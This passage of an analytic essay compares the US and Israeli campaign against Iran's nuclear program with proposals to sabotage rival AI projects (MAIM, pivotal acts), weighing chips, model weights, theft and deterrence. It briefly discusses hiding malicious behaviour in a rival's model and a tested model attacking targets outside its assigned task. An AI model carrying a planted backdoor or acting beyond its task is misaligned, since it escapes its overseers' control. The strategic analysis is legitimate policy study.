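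The fighting shrank after that but did not stop. American and Iranian forces had been exchanging fire almost daily for about two months, mostly without announcing it, according to an NBC News report that Asharq Al-Awsat summarized in November. In mid-November Trump called the war "effectively over" militarily, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. On 1 December he said he no longer needed an agreement, according to a CBS News report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

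An embargo and a lost war forced Iraq to admit inspectors in 1991. The blockade of Iran could in principle do the same, but only if Washington offered to lift it in return for access to the uranium. Without that offer, the blockade puts pressure on Iran's budget but gives its government no reason to let inspectors in.

### What inspectors know about the uranium and the sites

In June 2026 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and on 9 September it voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. A similar referral in 2006 led to a series of sanctions resolutions. This time the Security Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any new measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*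 (2026). The old sanctions had also come back into force a year earlier, which left fewer new penalties to threaten Iran with.

Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that since June 2025 his agency had not identified "any activity to repair or reconstruct" the facilities that the attacks of 2025 and 2026 had damaged. He said the agency still could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. According to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, he cautioned that remote monitoring was no substitute for access.

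Grossi's first statement covers only known, damaged sites and depends on what satellites can see. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, written five months after the June 2025 war, describes Iranian clean-up and fortification at these sites, and The Jerusalem Post published a February 2026 satellite image of a new roof at Isfahan. This work doesn't necessarily mean that Iran is rebuilding, but the roof stops satellites from seeing what is under it.

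In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. The agency did not know the plant's exact location or condition, or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel's attack in 2025 began on the day inspectors were due to visit the plant, and if it had come a week later, other governments would at least know where the plant was.

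The table below combines the reported attacks with estimates of where the 60% uranium is. The institute's figures come from Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The Natanz figure is the 441 kilograms minus the highest estimates for the other two sites.

| Site | Reported attacks | 60% uranium (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Isfahan tunnels | entrances hit in June 2025 | 265 to 287 |
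| Fordow | 12 penetrating bombs in June 2025 | up to 80, unconfirmed |
| Natanz | underground halls hit in June 2025, entrances in March 2026 | at least 74 |
| Declared enrichment plant at Isfahan | hit in June 2025, according to Iran | unknown |
| Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz | none in June 2025 | unknown |
| Khondab heavy-water plant | June 2025 and March 2026 | none declared |
| Bushehr power reactor | a structure 350 m away, March 2026 | none |

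An attacker would have to destroy or secure more than 90% of the stockpile to leave Iran with less than one bomb's worth. Sealing the Isfahan tunnels perfectly would still leave enough elsewhere for three or four bombs, if the institute's estimates are right.

The tunnels may not be sealed, since American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the uranium inside through a narrow opening. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which a small crew could carry out. The United States watches the site continuously and would probably notice, but it might have only hours to strike, whereas an attacker has months or years to detect and strike a ruined enrichment hall that is being rebuilt. Once the cylinders had left in an ordinary truck, intelligence services would have to find a workshop somewhere in a country more than three times the size of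 Iraq.

Iran has set conditions for letting inspectors back. Its ambassador to the IAEA said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Pezeshkian said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that the war had to end permanently first. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi rejects the safety argument because his inspectors have kept working in Ukraine throughout the war there.

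The only exception has been Bushehr, which inspectors visited in September 2026, but its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, and few people fear that Iran will make a bomb from that. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

### How long the program is delayed

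This evidence can be read to mean that the program has stopped and will stay stopped while the pressure lasts. The American government takes roughly this view. Rubio said in November that victory means Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, whether because it lacks the money or the equipment. Grossi's report that nobody has repaired the damaged plants and Gabbard's testimony both support this reading. Iranian engineers who started clearing a tunnel at Fordow would have to expect to be bombed within days.

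But the halt is weak evidence of what Iran could do if the pressure eased, and it may not extend to sites that foreign governments have not found. Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than 40 years, told Israel National News that the strikes had substantially delayed the program, but he was not certain that the damage would achieve more than "a delay of another two or three years". He thinks Iran still has the people, the knowledge and most or all of the equipment it needs.

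His estimate is only slightly longer than the Pentagon's after the June 2025 strikes, despite the much larger war since then. That fits the modest nuclear damage of March 2026. Most of the physical delay seems to have come from the first campaign, and the second mainly showed Iran that the attackers were willing to return.

Other analysts put more weight on what survived. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told *The New York Times* in August that "the capability is largely still there". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, argued that military action alone could not erase Iran's nuclear capabilities. His conclusion is not surprising, since his organization promotes negotiated limits. But Asculai, who comes from the Israeli nuclear establishment, largely agrees about what Iran has kept. Asculai also thinks a lasting solution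 requires inspections and an Iranian decision to give up the bomb.

Asculai and Geranmayeh can both be right, because restoring an enrichment industry would take Iran much longer than making one bomb from its stored uranium with hidden centrifuges, if it has any. Asculai's estimate should therefore not reassure anyone worried about a single bomb.

### Pickaxe Mountain

The attackers left at least one important site, Pickaxe Mountain, alone in 2025. It is a tunnel complex near Natanz, probably the one that Iran announced after the 2020 explosion destroyed its centrifuge workshop. The Institute for Science and International Security expected Iran to use it for work on centrifuges and thought it might also hold enriched uranium. Outside analysts believe its halls may be deeper than Fordow's. A satellite photograph from November 2025 showed Iran still digging there, with heaps of excavated rock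 outside the tunnels.

Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike the site, and a new report about it caused alarm in September 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). An attack would be difficult unless the planners knew of weak points like the ventilation shafts at Fordow. Otherwise, they could still collapse the entrances, but Iran could dig those out again.

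Grossi's finding that Iran has not repaired damaged sites does not cover Pickaxe Mountain, which was not damaged in June 2025. A government that wanted to enrich again would have little reason to clear the rubble at Fordow if it had a newer, deeper site for its centrifuges. Eslami has said that Iran built underground because the United States and Israel threatened to attack. Natanz, whose halls Israel hit with its own bombs, is shallower than Fordow, which seems to be shallower than Pickaxe Mountain.

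### Whether the war has made Iran want a bomb

The war may also have made Iran's leaders want a nuclear weapon more. Al-Monitor suggested in September that their case for building one might be growing as the war went on. Iran has been attacked twice without having a bomb, while no one has bombed North Korea since it tested one in 2006. The 2026 attack on Iran came two days after a round of talks, with more planned, and the attackers killed Khamenei, who had said publicly for years that Islam forbids nuclear weapons.

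The public evidence is mixed. In the June deal, Khamenei's successors renewed the promise not to build a bomb, and in September Pezeshkian repeated that Iran would accept verification on the right terms. These statements are weak evidence, because a government that had secretly decided to build a bomb would make them too. The lack of any visible rebuilding is also weak evidence, for the reasons already given.

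Iran has also discovered or confirmed that it can do great damage without a bomb. Closing the Strait of Hormuz has hurt its enemies' friends and the world economy more than anything it did in 2025. Its leaders might conclude that being able to close the strait is enough of a deterrent, or they might equally conclude that this deterrent failed, since the Americans knew about it and attacked anyway.

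Iran was apparently still hedging before the war. If its leaders now order a bomb, Iran could have one sooner than it would have without the war, even after losing years of enrichment capacity.

### The price of being able to strike again

The United States and Israel have shown that they can strike Iran repeatedly. American aircraft bombed it in June 2025, from February to April 2026, and again in June and July 2026, and they were still hitting missile launchers in November. Among earlier attackers of nuclear programs, only those that struck Iraq in the 1990s kept up this ability for so long at this distance. Iran has harmed its attackers in return in ways that Iraq and Syria did not.

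**American losses.** On 1 March an Iranian drone hit an operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six US Army Reserve soldiers. American and allied forces intercepted most of what Iran fired in those hours, but they did not detect this drone. Army investigators called the opening barrage "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II". In autumn the United States moved several military assets from the Gulf to Israel, where officials thought they would be safer.

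The war has also harmed Iran's neighbours. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant needed diesel generators for backup power, according to Grossi's June statement to the IAEA board. The United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates* describes the drones as Iranian. The war was meant to prevent a nuclear danger, but it came close to causing a radiation accident in a country that was not one of the attackers. Bahrain and Kuwait were still shooting down drones in the week of 18 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

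The blockade had turned back 163 ships by 4 December. The American command said in November that it had kept Iran from exporting more than $30 billion worth of crude oil, though roughly $1 billion worth had got through. Iran has responded by attacking shipping. The analysis firm Kpler counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, and said attacks were at their highest since May. Oil cost well over 30% more than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Unlike a bombing raid, a blockade works only while it continues, and the attacks on shipping and higher oil prices continue with it.

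Iran also still has a large missile arsenal. In April the White House claimed that the attacks had "razed" Iran's ballistic missile arsenal and destroyed more than 85% of its defence industry. An American intelligence assessment reported in the autumn estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how many missiles are ready to fire or how many more Iran can assemble from parts stored underground. Ledeen said that even 1,500 would be more than half of what Iran had before the war. Iran was adding missiles more slowly than before, but Israeli officers thought it was rearming for another major round of fighting.

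These costs have already affected what the attackers are willing to do, and support from allies and voters may run out long before the military capacity to strike again. Saudi Arabia and other friendly governments in the region asked Trump not to resume full-scale war, and he said he was taking "a little bit longer way" at their request. At home, Rubio admitted the war was unpopular. Democratic senators have not supported Trump's request for a $1.5 trillion defence budget, 42% more than the year before, and their party takes control of the Senate in January.

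Israel may be more willing. In late November Netanyahu's government was considering new strikes, according to CBS News' sources. The Associated Press reported that he had been a "step away" from ordering them and held back because he could not get American support, which his office denied. He had lost his majority in the October election, and his rival Gadi Eisenkot was close to forming a government. On 4 December Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once the new government was in place. Renewed strikes would be Israel's third campaign against Iran in about a year and a half.

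## What the record implies for plans to stop rival AI programs

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), published three months after the June 2025 strike on Fordow, compared its plan for handling rival AI projects to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". At the time, this suggested a short operation followed by retaliation the United States could bear. The comparison may still be good, but the campaign has since become a much longer and more expensive war.

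### How AI writers use the nuclear cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act assumes the largest lead. To melt every advanced AI chip, as in his best-known example, a developer would have to find millions of chips in dozens of countries, reach and destroy them all, stop factories from making more, and survive the response of every government, possibly including its own. No attacker of a nuclear program has had a lead close to that size. Yudkowsky argues that an AI far more capable than people could do what no government can, and nuclear history cannot refute that. But it does suggest that a developer whose lead is only in money, equipment or a year or two of progress should expect to delay its rivals rather than stop them.

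Yudkowsky has also proposed something closer to what governments have done. In a 2023 article in *Time*, he called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development, whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The article is quoted in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The superiority would come from many states acting together against a violator. The nearest precedent is Iraq after 1991, when the coalition that had just defeated it forced it to accept inspections.

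The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage during its atomic monopoly, or could have gained one, but did not press it. He asked whether a project with a decisive lead in AI would hold back in the same way, and doubted that an AI acting for itself would.

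The American nuclear monopoly is a weak example of restraint, because the United States had few bombs and little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were, and Truman's advisers thought an attack would fail. A better test would be a leader who was confident of winning with few losses and still chose not to attack, but no case in this history quite fits.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most detailed use of the nuclear record. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They argue that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to get sole control of it, and that expecting this sabotage gives each of them a reason to hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured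 AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against other targets.

"Superintelligence Strategy" says that the "relative ease" of sabotaging a rival's AI project means that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the leading AI powers' situation. Its historical examples include Stuxnet, Bertrand Russell's argument for threatening the Soviet Union, and American plans in the 1960s to stop China's nuclear program. These are good evidence that states, and even some pacifists, think about stopping a rival who is about to gain a dangerous weapon, but poor evidence that it is easy. Nobody carried out Russell's threat or the plans against China, and Stuxnet did not stop output at Natanz from rising.

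MAIM and the pivotal act make opposite assumptions about who attacks. The leader in AI carries out a pivotal act against everyone else. MAIM is mainly for the side that is behind, since it has the most to fear. That side needs no lead in AI, only enough spies, hackers and missiles to wreck a project that the leader cannot fully protect. Most past attackers of nuclear programs were stronger than their targets in general, and they often had the bomb themselves or an ally who did.

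### The argument over whether sabotage would work

MIRI accepts that states will not ignore a rival's bid for superintelligence, but doubts that sabotage could stop one. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers watch its performance closely. If an attacker corrupts the process, the developers can return to the last good saved copy and lose only the work done since. Malicious software could instead attack the hardware, but Stuxnet missed most of its target centrifuges even though they were all of one type and in one plant. An AI developer's chips may be of several makes and spread across many buildings run by different companies, and the operators could switch off the power when machines began to fail. MIRI also reports that in two war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept building, though more slowly.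 It notes that two games are a small sample.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to strike when a rival crosses a line unless it can detect the crossing, and it may need inspections to do that.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) made similar objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue that the victim could rebuild its data centres, move the training elsewhere or put it underground. They also argue that fear of the response might stop a state from attacking, since the American government declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They add that governments currently regard training an AI model as normal business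 and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Governments would have to become more alarmed by the training, or less outraged by the strikes, before anyone believed a threat to attack.

Later in 2025, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. In that case, he gave a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. Raising each estimate by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Delaney knows the literature well and takes the idea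 seriously, but he thinks China will probably not make the United States back down this way.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard. It only has to hold off the most dangerous projects "for some years", until governments can reach an agreement they can verify, rather than prevent superintelligence forever. They argue that even an undeterred rival would have to spend money and time protecting itself, which would slow it down. They also say the danger of a mistaken or premature attack comes from the race itself, because states that fear each other's AI would consider attacking even if no one had written a theory about it.

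That last point is convincing, and the nuclear record supports it, since governments planned such attacks long before anyone studied them. The claim about "some years" is harder to judge. Both sides agree that sabotage delays a project and differ mainly over how long the delay would be and whether it would be enough. In Iran, estimates of the delay from Stuxnet and from the June 2025 bombing ranged from months to years. The longest halts came from inspections, pressure from an ally, or, in Syria, a weak program followed by a civil war.

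The threat of attack may work better than attacks do. Iran lived under such a threat for most of two decades and had no finished bomb when Israel attacked in 2025. The threat may have discouraged it from taking the last step, but Iran still enriched uranium in stages to 60%, and no single stage provoked a large air attack at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human involvement. MIRI expects developers to approach that point as gradually as Iran approached weapons grade, automating a little more of the work each month. An attacker would have to decide how much automation justified starting a war.

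### Chips as a chokepoint, and models as know-how

The best reason to think that an attacker could stop a rival's AI program is that advanced AI depends on enormous numbers of specialized chips. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. A data centre resembles a plutonium reactor in that satellites can see it, it takes a long time to build, and a few bombs could wreck it. Iran could hide centrifuges inside a mountain because they need little space and power, whereas a data centre for training the largest models uses as much electricity as a city.

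However, destroying data centres would not by itself hold a rival back for long if it could still buy chips. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and an attacker destroys 90% of it, leaving the country with what it had more than three years earlier. If deliveries continue on the old schedule and there are buildings to put the chips in, the country gets back to its old level in about 11 months. Two years after the attack it has 3.1 times its original stock instead of 4 times, which puts it only about four months behind schedule. It recovers quickly because most of the chips it was ever going to own had not yet been made when the attack came. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens in any fast-growing industry.

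The chokepoint is therefore the supply of new chips. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's best AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block these supplies for months or years. Such an embargo would resemble France's refusal to rebuild Osirak more than the raid that destroyed it. It would also resemble General Groves's control of the known uranium in the 1940s, which did not hold the Soviets back because uranium turned out to be common. Advanced chips are more reliably scarce because they are extremely hard to make. But an embargo gives the target a strong incentive to learn, as Iraq did when it lost its French supplier.

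Everyone uses the same chip factories, so an attacker that relied on them would cut off its own supply by bombing them. Israel did not depend on the reactors it bombed at Osirak and al-Kibar. The factories are also in Taiwan, which the United States has an interest in protecting and China claims as its own territory.

A trained model is much harder to destroy than the chips. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored in a file that the owner can copy to other places before or during an attack. Iran's 60% uranium would fit in a few vehicles, but an attacker could still hope to find the cylinders, whereas destroying one copy of a file leaves the others intact. The engineers also know how to train the model, as Iran's engineers knew how to design centrifuges. An attacker could kill engineers, and Delaney lists assassinations among possible attacks, but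 AI companies employ thousands of engineers and publish some of what they learn.

A model's weights are useless without chips to run them on, much as Syria's fuel rods were useless without a reactor. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a country that lost most of its data centres could still use its best existing model on a smaller scale. Unlike destroying a reactor, which takes away the ability to make plutonium, destroying a data centre may take away only the ability to make the next model.

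Copying also helps a state that is behind. The Soviets stole bomb designs but still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium, whereas a spy who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and would then have less reason to attack. A defender of MAIM commented under their article that theft is itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. That is fair, though it stretches the word "sabotage". Theft also gives one more country the dangerous technology, which attackers of nuclear programs were trying to prevent.

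One kind of sabotage would exploit the fact that nobody fully understands what a model has learned. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious behaviour in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the Americans might then be afraid to use it for anything important. This method has the closest precedent of any in the debate, because Stuxnet similarly left the engineers at Natanz unable to trust their equipment. It wastes the victim's time without destroying anything, but the effect fades as the victim learns what to look for.

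### Attacking an equal

None of the attacks that delayed a nuclear program hit a state that already had nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all weaker than the countries that bombed them. The United States and China, which nearly all writers on AI have in mind, are both nuclear powers with large economies and skilled intelligence services. The nearest precedent for one attacking the other is an attack on the Soviet Union, also a great power, that planners considered in the 1940s but decided against.

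The model of preventive war by Bas and Coe suggests how much this matters. Two equal powers might each have a 50% chance of winning a war today. Suppose, as the advocates of MAIM do, that the state without superintelligence would have no chance at all once its rival had it. If the rival's cost of war is 0.1 and the discount factor 0.9, as in the earlier example, the model gives these results:

| Attacker's cost of war | Attack if the rival's yearly chance of success exceeds |
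|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 89% |
| 0.4 | never |

So it can make sense to attack an equal, because the loss from waiting is so large. But this assumes that superintelligence would make nuclear weapons useless. If the state that fell behind would still have a 30% chance of winning a war, because its missiles would still work, it should not attack even at the lowest cost in the table. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, since some warheads would probably survive any attempt. Governments that agree with him would have much less reason to start a war over AI than *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts.

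The model covers only full-scale war, and covert sabotage carries much less risk. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, American law professors writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, concluded that corrupting the data on which China trains its AI would rarely count as a use of force under international law. They noted that no state has called even Stuxnet a use of force. But the least risky forms of attack also achieve the least. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if developers protected their projects well enough against hackers, only physical attacks would remain a threat. An attacker would then have to choose between hacking, which would not work, and a physical attack, which might start a war. The United States faced a similar choice over China's nuclear program in 1964.

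A state that has fallen hopelessly behind might choose differently. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal from them. This worry is reasonable, since Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the likely response did not deter gravely threatened governments. But a weaker state would be attacking a stronger one, and the record has few examples of that. Iran's attack on Osirak in 1980 and Iraq's missile attack on Dimona in 1991 both failed.

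Governments ran the nuclear programs, but private companies own most of the leading AI models, and the data centres they use may also serve hospitals, banks and the attacker's own firms. A raid could therefore harm many people unconnected to the project. Delaney suggests that a government that wanted sabotage to remain possible without a war could build its data centres in remote places, away from military bases and cities.

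### A lead in thinking

Past attackers had a lead in aircraft, money, bombs and spies, whereas an attacker attempting a pivotal act would have an AI better than anyone else's at planning, research and finding weaknesses. Supporters of a pivotal act can argue that this lead is worth more than any earlier kind because better thinking improves all five of the attacker's capacities at once. The Americans' bombs did not help them find the Soviet reactors in 1948. A very capable AI might find hidden sites by combining evidence that no human team could read, and might also design ways to attack them.

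A more capable AI would still need weapons or other tools to stop a rival program. The planners of the American strike on Fordow had studied the site for years, but they also needed a new bomb, which took hundreds of test shots to develop. A more capable AI might have shortened the study, but it is less clear how much it could have shortened the tests. An article for the Modern War Institute cites research showing that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to change how countries worked. It also argues that a lead in finding hidden nuclear forces, for example, might not last long, because the other side would use AI to hide them better.

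Cyberattack is the use of an AI lead that would need the least equipment. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability under its own safety rules. Later that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a version tested before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that version completed a simulated attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

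These results show fast improvement, but they come from simulations. They are weak evidence of how a model would perform against a guarded site with unfamiliar equipment, as Natanz was for the people behind Stuxnet. Nobody had asked the model for that attack, and the targets were outside its assigned task, a problem that no attacker of a nuclear program had. Stuxnet's creators lost control of it even though it only did what they had written. A developer relying on an AI to disable its rivals, and nothing else, would need to control a system that can choose its own targets.

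The defender would have AI too. If the two leading countries were only months apart, as Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025, the defender's systems would be nearly as good at finding and fixing weaknesses as the attacker's were at exploiting them. The defender would also have the advantage of access to its own machines. A pivotal act therefore requires a lead so large that the defender's AI makes almost no difference, which is much more than just being first.

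### Projects that repair themselves

Iraq and Iran took years to find and train enough people to rebuild their nuclear programs. An AI project might use the AI itself to rebuild. If a copy of the model survived an attack, it could rewrite damaged software, help plan a new data centre and look for the weakness the attackers had used. It could not speed up chipmaking or construction without factories and workers, so it would help most after an attack on software and least after an attack on hardware.

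Barnett and Scher (2025), also of MIRI, conclude in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that once AI systems can do AI research, the time needed to break out of an agreed limit may be very short, even for a country with few chips. To lengthen it, countries might have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones, and Barnett and Scher see no easy way to verify that someone has deleted a file. Verifying the 2015 agreement with Iran was simpler because inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium.

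An attacker might not be able to keep sabotaging the same rival. Each attack reveals a method, which the victim then blocks, so the attacker might run out of methods. The record at Natanz, Iran's enrichment plant, suggests that this would take a while, since saboteurs got in again more than ten years after Stuxnet. But each operation needed a new way in, and a rival with capable AI would probably learn faster than Iran did.

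A halt lasts only as long as the attacker can detect rebuilding and strike again in time. An AI program might be rebuilt in months, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that even a rival's ordinary progress is harder to monitor than MAIM's proponents allow. Part of their answer is for states to stay vulnerable on purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to accept inspections and to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a serious escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they limited missile defences in 1972. But countries that feared strikes on their nuclear programs, such as Iraq and Iran, hid and buried what they could.

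### What a delay would be worth

A delay of a year or two would matter more in AI than it did in nuclear history, because AI advances faster. METR, a research group that measures AI systems, expresses their ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task a system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this horizon doubles every 4.2 months at an 80% success rate.

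Suppose the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, and two rivals both have systems that can do one working day's worth of work. One attacks the other and continues its own program at the same pace. If the attack sets the victim back 6 months, the attacker gets 1.5 doublings ahead, and its system can do tasks of nearly three days. If the setback lasts 12 months, or 3 doublings, the attacker's system can do 8 days of work. If it lasts 24 months, or 6 doublings, the attacker's system can do 64 working days of work, about three months of a person's time, while the victim's can still do only one day's.

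This weakens the objection that sabotage "only" delays. A country that gets the bomb two years late gets much the same bomb, but a two-year delay in AI could leave the victim facing AI far more capable than its own. The victim would therefore take even a setback of months seriously and want to retaliate. If the victim lost 18 months and then set the attacker back 12, the attacker would gain only 1.5 doublings. Both would also have lost ground to any third country that stayed out.

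The calculation assumes that the victim rebuilds at today's speed. If AI also speeds up rebuilding, the setback shrinks. The table assumes that rebuilding starts at today's speed and that this speed doubles every 12 months.

| Repair work, in months at today's speed | Doublings lost at today's speed | Actual months, with repair speeding up | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.3 |
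| 12 | 3 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 6 | 15 | 3.8 |

In the last row, the attacker's system ends up with a horizon about 14 times as long as the victim's, instead of 64 times. The benefit shrinks most for the largest attacks, which are also the most likely to start a war.

But AI progress might speed up too, which would make each month of delay matter more. If horizons began to double every two months, the victim of a 15-month setback would lose 7.5 doublings, more than in the 24-month setback at the old pace. So whether sabotage becomes more or less useful as AI improves depends on whether research or repair speeds up more. Research on software could speed up a great deal, but replacing chips, transformers and buildings probably could not. That favours an attacker who destroys hardware, although this is the most dangerous kind of attack to make. The victim could recover quickly from an attack on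 software alone, so the attacker would gain only a short lead.

The gap also closes early if the victim can steal or buy a better model. Iran could not buy 90% enriched uranium on the market, but developers have released some capable models that anyone can download. A country that lost its best system might start again from one of those, perhaps a year or less behind. The attacker's lead would then be measured against publicly available models rather than what the victim could build alone.

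### What the time would be for

The attacker would have to use the time it gained. In Yudkowsky's scheme no further step is necessary, because nobody is left who could build a dangerous AI. Under MAIM the delay is supposed to lead to an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would give them one. Iran is a mixed precedent. Sabotage came before the 2015 agreement, but sanctions probably did more to produce it, and the larger attacks of 2025 and 2026 drove inspectors out.

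Several critics would rather start with the agreement. MIRI wants the limit set much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, where other countries could see a violation while there was still time to respond. Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, because an AI program needs them, they are hard to make and inspectors can count them. MIRI accepts that people would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, is less hopeful. She classes advanced AI as an information technology, like the internet and the radio spectrum, and finds that states have made binding agreements about weapons but only loose ones about information.

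Two proposals from RAND would reduce the reasons to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry hard to knock out, so that an attack would gain little. This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which depends on projects staying easy to wreck. Cold War strategists had the same disagreement about missiles, and mostly concluded that missiles able to survive an attack made one less likely. Survivable missiles had that effect because neither side expected the other's to improve by themselves. A well-protected AI project would keep improving, so its protection would not reassure a rival who feared where it was heading.
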